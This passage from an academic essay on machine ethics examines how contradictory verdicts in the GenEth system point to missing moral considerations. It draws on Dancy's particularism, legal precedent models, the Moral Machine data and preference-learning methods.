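Verdicts about medication reminders may depend on the order in which cases are presented, even though these cases are less dramatic than runaway boxcars. A 2025 study, *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found order effects in dilemmas that produced little emotion, and even in judgments about whether an action broke a rule. The effect disappeared or became symmetrical when the dilemmas involved sacrificing objects instead of people. In *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that changing how they asked for a judgment could also reverse which of two actions people considered morally worse.

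The reasons people give may be unreliable too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Pushing a man in front of the boxcar and dropping him through a trapdoor both use his death as a means, so the doctrine treats them alike. Yet 60% of non-philosophers who had read about the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read about the trapdoor. Presumably the push made the two stories seem more different, and participants used the doctrine to explain the difference, although it has nothing to do with physical contact. The gap among philosophers was smaller (63% against 57%) and could have been chance. An ethicist explaining why two verdicts differ could likewise name a feature that had little to do with the difference.

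### Ask again before adding a duty

Re-asking should therefore come before adding a duty. It takes the ethicist a few minutes, whereas a mistaken duty needs a score in every case and affects verdicts on dilemmas that nobody has considered. Re-asking afterwards would also not be a fair test, because an ethicist who has just told the program that interaction separates two patients has a reason to stand by both verdicts.

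If the ethicist gives their usual answer to a difficult dilemma 86% of the time, a single verdict has a 14% chance of being the unusual one. If the program takes the majority of three answers, that chance falls to about 5%, and with five answers it falls to about 2%. This assumes the answers are independent, so the ethicist should not see their earlier ones, and it would help to leave some days between sessions and mix in other dilemmas. Easy cases need less repetition, because people rarely changed their minds about the easy kidney choices.

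Repetition averages out only random changes. It won't remove an order effect if the ethicist always sees the patient who declines before the patient who doesn't respond. The program should sometimes reverse the order of the two dilemmas and vary the wording, especially where the ethicist could describe the same fact as a harm or as a lost benefit.

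## Is the new consideration a duty or only a condition on an old one?

If the ethicist judges both dilemmas again, stands by both verdicts and names what makes the difference, GenEth turns whatever the ethicist names into a duty to maximise or minimise it. But a fact that changes a verdict may only affect whether something else is a reason for or against an action, or how strong a reason it is.

### Reasons and the conditions they depend on

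The philosopher Jonathan Dancy draws this distinction in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), and Vorobej goes through his examples in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (2012). If a woman is in trouble and needs help, that is a reason to help her. If you are the only other person around, the reason is stronger, although being the only person around isn't itself a reason to do anything. If the trouble is all her own fault, the reason is weaker. Dancy calls facts that strengthen a reason intensifiers and facts that weaken one attenuators.

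An enabling condition lets something else count as a reason without being a reason itself. For example, a promise gives you a reason to do what you promised only if you are able to do it and nobody forced you to promise, but neither condition is itself a reason to do it.

In a duty profile, only the reason needs a column. The other facts change the number in it, as in this illustration with invented degrees:

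| Situation | Role of the added fact | Degree of helping on beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| She needs help | none | +2 |
| She needs help and nobody else is around | intensifier | +3 |
| She needs help but it is all her own fault | attenuator | +1 |
| She needs help but you can't reach her | missing enabling condition | 0 |

Vorobej thinks Dancy has more categories than he needs. He reduces them to two, facts that are reasons and facts that are irrelevant on their own but change the support a reason gives. He also points out that leaving an enabling condition out of an argument is different from denying it. Similarly, a profile with no column for threats doesn't show that nobody made a threat.

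Dancy's distinction supports his holism about reasons, the view that the same fact can be a reason for something in one case and a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. His Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Moral Particularism*, starts with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it, but not if he is sweating from torturing somebody.

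The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason always counts in the same direction. Ross was an atomist about his basic duties, and GenEth's principles are atomist too. Dancy's particularism goes further than holism, because he also denies that moral thought depends on principles. Chappell's (2005) review of Dancy's book, *Ethics without Principles*, points out that particularism has to be more than the observation that circumstances alter cases. Another review, in the TLS, notes that Dancy officially argues only that reasons could vary with context, and that showing they do would take a further argument. So even if he is right, each duty on a particular list might still always count in the same direction.

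### A promise made under threat

In an invented example, Anna has promised to lend her neighbour her van on Saturday but now wants to use it to help a friend move house. Keeping the promise scores +1 on fidelity and −1 on benefit, and breaking it scores the reverse. In one dilemma she promised freely, and the ethicist says she should keep the promise. In the other, the neighbour threatened to hurt her unless she promised. She has nothing more to fear from him, and the ethicist says she should break the promise. The positive cases are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which contradict each other.

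The ethicist can't resolve this just by adding the threat as a feature. The neighbour has already threatened Anna, so the feature would have the same degree whether she keeps the promise or breaks it, and the differential would be 0. Any fact about the situation as a whole cancels out in this way. The ethicist has to describe the threat in a way that distinguishes the two actions. For example, keeping the promise would mean doing something Anna never freely agreed to. GenEth could then infer a duty to maximise voluntariness, with −1 for keeping the promise and +1 for breaking it.

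Alternatively, the ethicist could leave the list of duties alone and score both actions 0 on fidelity when somebody extracted the promise by threat. Both repairs remove the contradiction:

| Repair | Free promise (keep it) | Promise under threat (break it) |
|---|---|---|
| Add voluntariness as a third duty | (2, −2, 0) | (−2, 2, 2) |
| Set fidelity to 0 under threat | (2, −2) | (0, 2) |

With the new duty, this principle fits both cases:

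(Δfidelity ≥ 1 and Δvoluntariness ≥ −1) or Δvoluntariness ≥ 1

With fidelity set to 0, this one does:

Δfidelity ≥ 1 or (Δfidelity ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ 1)

The two approaches lead to different verdicts in a dilemma that involves no promise. A man threatens Anna to make her drive an injured stranger to hospital. The police take the man away before she sets off, but the stranger still needs a lift. Driving him scores 2 higher on benefit than leaving him and, if doing what the man demanded counts as less voluntary, 2 lower on voluntariness. The principle that treats voluntariness as a new duty then favours leaving the stranger where he is, while the principle that treats it only as a condition on an old duty correctly favours driving him.

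A defender of the new duty could reply that Anna would now be driving him of her own accord. But then she would also be keeping her promise of her own accord, since the neighbour can no longer hurt her, and the duty would not separate the two promises.

A better reply is that GenEth can learn from the mistake. If the ethicist enters the stranger's case as (0, 2, −2), a principle with three clauses fits all the verdicts:

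(Δfidelity ≥ 1 and Δvoluntariness ≥ −1)
or (Δbenefit ≥ 1 and Δvoluntariness ≥ 1)
or (Δfidelity ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ 1)

Voluntariness no longer affects the decision unless another duty is involved. If someone had threatened Anna to make her give to one of two equally good charities, this principle would favour neither. So GenEth can represent some enabling conditions, but only as duties with a score in every case.

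Verdicts alone may therefore not show which repair is right, but Ross's remark about broken promises suggests another test. If voluntariness merely outweighs fidelity, Anna still has a duty to keep her word and owes her neighbour some amends for breaking it, whereas if fidelity is 0, she owes him nothing. It would be strange for her to owe him amends for breaking a promise he got by threatening her, so setting fidelity to 0 seems the better description.

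### When a reason changes direction

In GenEth, doing better on a duty always counts in an action's favour, so a consideration that counts for an action in one dilemma and against it in another can't be a single duty.

Pleasure may be such a consideration. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, gives the familiar example that pleasure is often a reason to do something, but may be a reason against it if sadistic. Suppose a town must choose between two concerts that differ only in how much the audience would enjoy them. The more enjoyable one is better, so the positive case is 1 on pleasure and 0 on every other duty. Now suppose the choice is between two equally cruel public floggings, one of which the crowd would enjoy slightly more. If the less enjoyable flogging is preferable, the positive case is −1 on pleasure and the negative case is 1. The same tuple is then a positive case for the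 concerts and a negative case for the floggings. Adding a duty to minimise cruelty wouldn't help, because the floggings are equally cruel, so its differential would be 0.

The ethicist could split pleasure into innocent pleasure, with a duty to maximise it, and pleasure in suffering, with a duty to minimise it. The positive cases become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a principle can fit both. If pleasure in suffering has no moral weight, the ethicist can score it 0 and needs no second duty.

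A holist would expect innocent pleasure to have exceptions too, and might doubt that the splitting ever ends. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. He also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. If he is right, at least one duty to minimise harm always counts the same way.

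Particularists face a different problem if they also deny that any finite rule could combine reasons into a verdict. GenEth's principles are such rules. Selim Berker argues that without such a rule, it is unclear what "counting in favour" of an action means (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). Dancy could accept a rule, but Berker thinks this would commit him to many exceptionless principles.

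### Why does the patient's silence matter?

In the medication example, the duty to maximise interaction came from a case in which a patient didn't respond to a reminder. The contradiction showed that the three existing duties and their scores couldn't fit the verdicts, but not that interaction matters in itself. Anderson and Anderson say only that the overseer needs to know the patient is not responding.

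The most obvious reason the overseer needs to know is that the patient may have collapsed. If that is the reason, silence matters as evidence of harm. Anderson and Anderson keep "meta-features" such as probability and time out of the principle and leave them to the parts of a system that calculate the current scores. Evidence belongs there too, so under their approach silence should change the score for harm instead of adding a duty.

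Whole-number scores can hide a small risk of serious harm. Suppose one in twenty silent patients has collapsed, and failing to notify the overseer scores −2 on harm if the patient has collapsed and 0 otherwise. The average score is −0.1, which rounds to 0, so the risk disappears from the profile. A finer scale would avoid this, as would scoring the worst outcome that is reasonably likely.

The system might also wait a few minutes and remind the patient again, and an answer would show that he is conscious. In their 2013 paper, Anderson and Anderson say that a future version should consider whether an action can wait. GenEth's medication dilemma has only two options, notifying and not notifying.

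Silence might also affect autonomy. Someone who says no has made a decision that the system can respect, but someone who says nothing may not have decided anything. Making a decision would then be an enabling condition on the duty to respect autonomy. The silent patient's case scores +1 on autonomy for not notifying and −1 for notifying, the same as for the patient who declines. If both scores should be 0, the positive case is (0, 2, 0) on harm, benefit and autonomy. It no longer contradicts the earlier case, and this principle fits all four verdicts without a duty about interaction:

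Δharm ≥ 1
or Δbenefit ≥ 3
or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ 1)
or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The last clause covers the silent patient. Under it, even a small benefit is enough reason to notify if notifying does no harm and doesn't override the patient's wishes.

However, the Andersons write that the patient "refuses to respond, one way or the other". If he hears the reminder and deliberately ignores it, he has made a kind of decision, and autonomy should still count. The right score depends on why he is silent, and the system may not have that information.

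Suppose a patient with no medicine due is reading in the garden and wants to be left alone. If notifying the overseer would provide interaction, it scores 2 higher on interaction and 2 lower on autonomy. One clause of GenEth's final principle requires only Δinteraction ≥ 1, so the system would notify the overseer. This isn't a fair test of the medication principle, which covers only missed medicine. But the later eldercare robot has a duty to minimise non-interaction that isn't limited to medication, so its designers would need to deal with patients like this one.

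There is still a good case for a duty about interaction. Someone who has spoken to nobody for three days is missing something, even if he is healthy and has taken his medicine. A carer who knew this would have a reason to visit him. With a separate duty, loneliness and a stroke don't have to be measured on the same scale, as they would if isolation were counted as a harm. A separate duty is also more practical, because a robot can observe that someone isn't interacting more easily than it can estimate his risk of illness.

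This defence works for prolonged isolation, but not for a patient who ignores one reminder. Notifying the overseer might get him some company, but that isn't why the ethicist said to do it. His silence is better treated as evidence about his health and whether he has made a decision.

### Rewriting the old duty

Another possibility is to make an existing duty more precise, as Henry Richardson proposed in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). His method, specification, adds details to a general norm, such as who must do what and in which circumstances. "Keep your promises" might become "keep the promises you made freely", and "respect the patient's autonomy" might become "respect the decisions the patient has made". In *Specifying Specification*, Paulo (2016) describes the method as a highly acclaimed way to make ethical theories stable.

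In GenEth, a promise made under threat would score 0 on the more precise version of fidelity. The numbers are the same as before, but now they have a written reason. Someone who didn't know the verdict could apply the definition to a new promise, so it would be harder to choose scores just to get the desired answer.

Specifying a duty doesn't remove the need for judgment. Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that principles can keep judgments from being arbitrary, but that resolving conflicts between principles still requires judgment. A more precise duty of fidelity might still conflict with beneficence, as Anna's free promise does.

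Dancy would probably object that the rewriting has no obvious end. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism, he considers someone who adds that the promise must not be to do something immoral, then that it must not have been made under duress, and so on. He thinks even a complete list would only guarantee that there was a reason to act. The reason itself would still be that you had promised. A programmer might not mind this, because a program can use the longer definition whether or not every part of it is a reason. But the length is a practical problem, since someone has to check all the conditions.

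### Principles that allow exceptions

Hedged principles don't list their exceptions. Väyrynen (2009), in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, argues that people can understand such a principle without knowing any particular list of exceptions. They need to know the "normative basis" of a reason, which is whatever makes it a reason. The reason is absent when its basis is absent.

Players of the board game Diplomacy constantly lie to each other. Väyrynen considers two explanations of why lying is normally wrong. If it is wrong because it undermines trust, it may be acceptable in Diplomacy because lies there don't damage trust outside the game. If it is wrong because people are owed the truth, it may be acceptable because the players have agreed to a game that involves lying. Both explanations may allow lying in Diplomacy, but they could lead to different judgments about a lie that deceives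 someone who is owed the truth without affecting trust in general.

The same approach would make the disagreement about interaction easier to test. The patient's silence may matter because someone should check that he is well, or because he lacks company. The first is no reason to notify when a nurse can already see that he is well, and the second is no reason when his daughter is with him. The ethicist could judge one case in which a nurse can see that the patient is well but he has no company, and another in which he has company but may be ill. GenEth doesn't record the basis of a duty, so it would need an extra question to find out which facts to vary.

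Dancy accepts that whenever something is a moral reason, there is an explanation of why it is one. But as Väyrynen reports, he thinks such explanations are "stubbornly particular" and need not generalise. He could agree that the threat is why Anna's promise gives her no reason, but deny that this depends on any principle about promises.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people with practical wisdom couldn't reliably judge new cases unless reasons followed patterns. In their view, a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of conditions can enable or defeat them in regular ways. A default principle states what a consideration does when nothing defeats it. For example, a promise to do something is a reason to do it unless something about the situation explains why it isn't. This is compatible with holism, because a promise can still fail to be a reason.

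According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy replies to this kind of argument that holism would make any such principles "cosmic accidents". They might happen to be true, but the reasons wouldn't depend on them. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether they are accidents depends on what moral properties are. If being good were the same as being non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that malicious pleasure is never good. Critics of their argument also doubt that people with practical wisdom are reliable in every new situation, and a more limited ability might not require exceptionless principles.

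GenEth only needs a pattern to continue in new cases, so it could use a reliable one even if Dancy were right that the pattern was an accident. But Anderson and Anderson also want the clauses of a principle to justify what a machine does. That justification depends on whether the machine breaks Anna's promise because voluntariness outweighs fidelity or because the promise never bound her. Knoks, who has built formal models of principles both as separate contributions and as hedged rules, suggests that these two kinds of principle may be closer than people think. Two such models might recommend the same action for Anna but still differ on whether she owes her neighbour an apology.

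## How else can a missing consideration be found?

GenEth relies on an ethicist to explain how two dilemmas with the same scores differ. Lawyers, psychologists and programmers have other ways to find what a description or rule leaves out.

| Method | Sign that something is missing | Who names it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | two dilemmas have the same scores and opposite verdicts | the ethicist | a principle must fit every case |
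| Distinguishing a precedent | an earlier decision points to a result the judge thinks wrong | the judge | the earlier decision must still stand |
| Retraining a neural network | a teacher rejects one of its classifications | the teacher | cases left out of the training |
| Predicate invention | the rules are long or don't fit | the program, sometimes with a user's help | shorter or more accurate rules |
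| Comparing a simple model with a flexible one | the flexible model predicts better | a researcher | accuracy and new experiments |
| Modelling hidden context | people's choices imply widely spread scores for one option | nobody | nothing, since it names nothing |
| Proposals by a language model | preferences that nobody has explained | the language model | predictions of people's choices |

Some of these methods only combine facts already in the record, such as a pedestrian's age and whether the light was red. That can improve a rule, but someone has to add a new fact to separate two dilemmas with identical descriptions, because any combination of the recorded facts is the same in both.

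### How courts distinguish precedents

In common law systems, earlier decisions constrain later ones, but a judge can "distinguish" a precedent, which means not following it because the new case differs in a relevant way. Suppose a customer was running through a shop and slipped on a wet floor, and the court made the shop pay because the floor was wet. A second customer also runs and slips on a wet floor, but she had just passed a warning sign. The judge can rule for the shop because of the sign. The rule that a shop pays if its floor is wet then has an exception for customers who ignore a warning.

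The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson described two limits on such changes. A later court may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in the original case. So the judge couldn't make an exception for customers who run, because the first customer was running too.

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal account of precedent based on reasons, and showed that it is equivalent to this picture of narrowing rules. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) sets out the account's definitions. A case has an outcome, a reason for that outcome, and a set of factors that each favour one side. The reason is one or more of the winning side's factors. The decision ranks that reason above every reason for the losing side present in the case. A later court may not make a decision that ranks two reasons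 in the opposite order.

GenEth's two medication cases with a small benefit fit this format. In both, the patient has not agreed to take the medicine.

| Patient | Factors for notifying | Factor against | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| declines | small benefit | has not agreed | do not notify | has not agreed |
| does not respond | small benefit, no response | has not agreed | notify | no response |

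In the first verdict, the lack of agreement outweighs the small benefit. If nobody had recorded that the second patient didn't respond, the small benefit would be the only possible reason to notify, and notifying for that reason would reverse the ranking. Anyone who wants to notify therefore has to name another factor. The lack of a response is one, and ranking it above the lack of agreement is consistent with the first verdict.

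This check is weak because it would accept even an irrelevant factor, such as "It is Tuesday", if someone listed it as favouring notification. Real courts have further safeguards, since judges usually publish their reasons and a higher court can reject them. The model also treats an unrecorded factor as absent. If the first patient had also been silent but nobody recorded it, the check would still accept the false distinction. GenEth has the same problem when an ethicist leaves a new duty at 0 in an old case where it was at stake.

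Canavotto and Horty applied this approach to machine ethics in their 2022 paper *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*. In the abstract of a talk on the work (University of Maryland, *Ilaria Canavotto / Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, 2023), Canavotto says that people can build up a body of norms in a piecemeal and distributed way. For a robot childminder, for example, several people could each add decisions about particular situations, without anyone first writing a complete set of rules. GenEth also learns from one case at a time, but it may have to relearn its whole principle when a new case arrives, whereas Canavotto and Horty's approach just adds the new decision to the earlier ones.

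Every factor in the reason model has to favour one side, so it is awkward to record a consideration that only affects how much another one counts, such as a threat that cancels a promise. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) allow for this in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* by giving each reason a weight that other facts can cancel, raise or lower, as in Dancy's account. A genetic algorithm estimates the weights from cases with known answers by repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. Someone who has found a missing fact can add it either as a new reason or as something that changes the weight of an existing one, but the algorithm doesn't discover which facts belong in the model.

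### When the precedents already conflict

Horty's original account assumes that the precedents are consistent. If each decision had to leave the whole collection consistent, one existing contradiction would rule out new decisions on any subject. To avoid this, Horty suggests requiring only that a new decision add no inconsistencies, and Canavotto develops this suggestion.

Suppose the two medication cases are recorded with only the small benefit and the lack of agreement, and their verdicts are opposite. Each reason then outranks the other. For a third patient with the same two reasons, either decision is permissible because neither adds a new inconsistency. If a fourth patient would also come to harm without the medicine, the system has to notify. Not notifying would rank the lack of agreement above the small benefit and harm together. That would contradict the earlier verdict to notify,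 where the small benefit alone outranked the lack of agreement, because adding harm can only strengthen the case for notifying.

So the contradiction has limited effects, and the system can still act, because Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible. Ten factors on each side produce more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but her method needs at most 150 comparisons to check whether a decision is permissible if there are 50 precedents for each side.

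If both decisions are permissible and each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring the one that conflicts with fewer precedents and has at least as many supporting it. This doesn't settle the third patient's case, which has one precedent on each side. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, instead treat precedents as uncertain evidence. Their program learns from data how reliable each precedent is and gives a decision with a confidence score.

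Neither approach looks for a missing factor, which is sensible for a court that must decide a case today but could leave an avoidable contradiction in place. In one of Canavotto's examples, two people ask to be taxed in a foreign country instead of at home. Both have a permanent job there but have spent only one month in the country. Mr A loses because of the short stay. Mrs B, who has also opened a bank account there, wins because of her job. The decisions conflict because they rank the job and the short stay in opposite orders.

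But if Mrs B had won because of her job *and* her bank account, the decisions would have been consistent, since Mr A had no account. The record already included a factor that could separate the cases, and the court had just given too broad a reason. GenEth doesn't record reasons for verdicts, so it can't have this kind of contradiction, but it also can't show that an ethicist gave the right verdict for too broad a reason.

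### Guarini's neural networks

In his 2006 article *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might show how someone could learn to judge moral cases without principles. He trained a network on cases of killing and letting die, with various motives and consequences. It gave plausible answers to many cases it had not been trained on.

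In a later version, every case describes Jack or Jill killing someone or allowing someone to die. The network receives the description one phrase at a time, through eight input units. Its 24 hidden units combine the inputs, and another 24 units keep a copy of the hidden units' previous state, so earlier phrases can affect how the network processes later ones. Its single output should be 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

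The hidden units can learn that a motive matters for killing but not for letting die, even if nobody has listed that combination. They can't learn about something the inputs don't describe, such as whether the victim consented. If two cases have the same inputs and opposite labels, training that minimises the squared error pushes the output towards the average of the labels, which is 0. An output that stays near 0 may therefore indicate a contradiction, or the network may need more training.

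Guarini thought that classifying cases was easier to explain without principles than reclassifying them. Suppose the teacher labels a killing impermissible and later decides that the label was wrong. Retraining will change the network's answer, but the decision to change the label comes from outside the network. Guarini argued that a machine that cannot question its initial instruction would need perfect designers, and that principles best explain how people revise their classifications.

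One way to revise them is to compare contrast cases, which differ in only one feature, like Rachels's story of Smith and Jones. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also emphasises standards that can describe how cases are similar and are short and simple enough for a person to survey. A network may use a similarity that nobody can state, and an ethicist would then struggle to decide whether it matters. Contrast cases help people choose among features someone has already described, but as with GenEth, a person has to notice any others.

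### Inventing a predicate

GenEth learns its principles by inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit a set of examples. Some programs of this kind can also invent a predicate, a new term to use in their rules.

The standard illustrations come from family trees. Suppose a program knows who is whose mother and father, and has to learn what a grandparent is. It could use four rules: a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. Or it could invent a predicate that holds between a person and their mother or father:

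- X is *p* of Y if X is the mother of Y
- X is *p* of Y if X is the father of Y
- X is a grandparent of Y if X is *p* of someone who is *p* of Y

A person would call *p* "parent", but the program has only a definition for it, not a name. Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine's program CIGOL (1988) therefore prompted the user to name or reject a predicate it proposed. This resembles GenEth's dialogue, except that the program proposes the concept and the person recognises it.

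Predicate invention could make ethical rules clearer. A program might find that several rules include both that a patient understands his condition and that nobody is pressuring him, and combine the two into one predicate. A bioethicist would recognise this predicate as something close to autonomy. It is worth keeping if it makes the rules shorter or helps them do better on new cases.

But if two people have the same recorded relationships, *p* applies to both or to neither. A program could avoid this by listing the cases to which a new predicate applies, but that would be as circular as choosing scores to fit the verdicts.

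### Fifteen million choices about who dies

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare both. It collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians to look for features that a simple model had missed.

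Their simple model gives each side a value:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of pedestrians of type i, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and uᵢ is the value of one of them. Each fₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to that side and 0 if not, and λₘ is the principle's strength. At first there were two principles: a penalty for having to swerve to save a side, and a penalty for pedestrians who were crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is then

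e^(v left) / (e^(v left) + e^(v right))

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same information. The simple model had 22 parameters, and the network had more than three thousand. The simple model did better with few decisions to learn from, but the network overtook it as the data grew. The network's advantage showed that the recorded facts contained patterns the simple model did not capture.

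The obvious next step would be to look at the dilemmas where the simple model was furthest from people's answers. But in a dataset this large, the biggest gaps are often noise. If f is the true pattern, g the simple model, y the recorded answer and σ² the variance of the noise, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The researcher wants to find where f and g differ, but noise in the data can distort that difference. In the dilemma with the biggest gap, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, while the simple model predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% figure was probably an error in the data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network, which had learned from all the dilemmas and predicted 16.8% for this one.

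The largest disagreements between the two models were more informative. Many involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, with the car heading for the person. Most participants chose to swerve and kill the animal. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals regardless of other factors. Another group of errors suggested a principle that favours the young over the old.

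They then added principles for four other contrasts: fit and fat people, larger and smaller groups, women and men, and people of high and low status. In later rounds, they added finer distinctions and combinations of features.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple model with two principles | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With additional contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
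| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The whole process raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or 12 more correct predictions per thousand. This small gain closed the gap with the network while keeping the model readable. The Moral Machine's designers had deliberately built the six contrasts into the dilemmas, which makes some of the discoveries less surprising. Agrawal and colleagues didn't start with those contrasts in the model, so recovering them shows that the method can find features known to be there.

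The researchers also ran three preregistered experiments, recording their predictions beforehand. In the first, participants chose between saving a dog and saving one of four kinds of man. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than the other men, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.

The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In the simple model, adding an adult to both sides should make no difference, because it adds the same value to each, but in the Moral Machine data it did make a difference when the child's side was crossing illegally. Participants seemed to excuse a child alone, but not a child with an adult who should have known better. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight predictions of no difference held. Age here affects how much illegal crossing counts against someone,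 so it works like one of Dancy's attenuators and is not only another reason to save a child.

In the third experiment, participants treated some pedestrians less generously when there was no crossing signal. Without a signal, a woman or an athlete in the car's path had a chance of being saved about halfway between the chances for legal and illegal crossing. A man or a large person had a chance close to that for illegal crossing. All eight of the researchers' predictions about this effect held.

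These experiments test whether a feature affects people's choices, not whether it should. Nobody would want a self-driving car to learn a duty to give women the benefit of the doubt but not men. An ethicist who knew that people made this distinction might well change some verdicts instead of adding a feature.

This method also needs far more data than GenEth has. A neural network trained on four medication cases would be useless for finding what the principle leaves out. Like an invented predicate, each new feature combined facts already in the record. Agrawal and colleagues say the original network seemed able to construct the six contrasts by itself once it had enough data.

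The last row of the table shows how much disagreement remained. A rule that gave the majority's answer to each dilemma would match 80.4% of these decisions, and no rule based on the dilemmas alone could match more. This figure is optimistic, especially for dilemmas that few people judged, because it comes from the same data used to find the majorities. As with the minority answers in the test of GenEth, another fact about the dilemmas couldn't explain the remaining 19.6%, but a fact about the people judging them might.

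### Hidden context in preference data

Chatbot developers often have the same problem. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to score preferred answers higher. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model's input usually includes the question and the answers, but not everything that led someone to choose one.

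Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their choices to leave the grant out, which helps them slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

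Suppose 80% of users get a value of 1 from an answer without the grant and 0 from one with it, while the other 20% get 0 without it and 10 with it. Including the grant gives a higher average value, 2 instead of 0.8. But four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, since comparisons don't record how much each user cares. The labels conflict because the data leaves out users' incomes.

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model estimates a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then

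Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance is a sign that hidden context may be affecting people's choices. The developer can then train the chatbot to avoid answers that have a good average but are very bad on some plausible scores.

This method detects a problem but doesn't identify its cause. It wouldn't identify income, for example, so the developer would have to ask users or collect more information about them. The variance is also hard to estimate. If 70% of people prefer A, the formula fits a difference in means of about 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a difference of about 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Comparisons with other answers can help distinguish these cases, but *Distributional Preference Learning* leaves open when the method estimates the distributions accurately. Random changes of mind, such as those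 in the kidney studies, can also produce conflicting labels when no consideration is missing.

GenEth would benefit from recording who gave each verdict and in what circumstances. Adding the ethicist's name to the data could explain a conflict between two ethicists, but an ethicist's preference for notifying an overseer isn't a reason to do so.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read a full description of a dilemma, including details that nobody scored. It may therefore detect that one patient refuses while the other stays silent, even if their duty profiles are identical. Language models could also help people think of the contradictory cases that GenEth requests.

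*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries something similar on preferences between chatbot answers. Findeis and colleagues gave a language model pairs of answers together with people's choices, and prompted it for principles that could explain those choices. They grouped similar proposals, then tested each one by having a language model use it to predict the choices. They put the principles that predicted best into a short "constitution", then measured how well a language model could reproduce people's choices by following it.

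In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the differences between answers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then described these features in words. Across seven datasets, a few of these features accounted for most of what a model that is harder to interpret could predict about people's preferences. One feature showed that users of a popular site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

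Both methods can find something nobody had thought to list, and both test it on people's choices. But neither test used ethicists' conflicting verdicts on dilemmas, and the vote against refusals again shows that a feature can predict a preference without justifying it. A language model also can't reliably detect a fact that the description leaves out, such as a nurse being in the room. Horty co-leads a project that, according to the Vienna research funder WWTF, is meant to combine language models with logic and legal reasoning to acquire norms, so that people could inspect what a system had learned.

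Another problem is that a fluent language model can easily suggest a hundred differences between two dilemmas. Suppose there are five pairs of dilemmas with identical profiles and opposite verdicts. An irrelevant feature that appears at random in one dilemma of each pair has a 1 in 32 chance of always appearing in the one where the verdict was to notify. Among a hundred such independent features, about three would match the verdicts by luck, and the chance that at least one would is 96%.

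With ten pairs, the chance that any of the features would pass falls to about 9%. Choosing one feature using the first five pairs and testing it on new pairs would be better still. As with a new degree, people who don't know the verdicts should decide which dilemmas have the feature.

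## What does a contradiction show about a list of duties?

If an ethicist stands by opposite verdicts on two dilemmas with the same profile, the profiles are usually missing something. This finding is about one program's list and a handful of cases, and its implications for lists of duties in general depend on what the list was for and how it was incomplete.

### Three kinds of incompleteness

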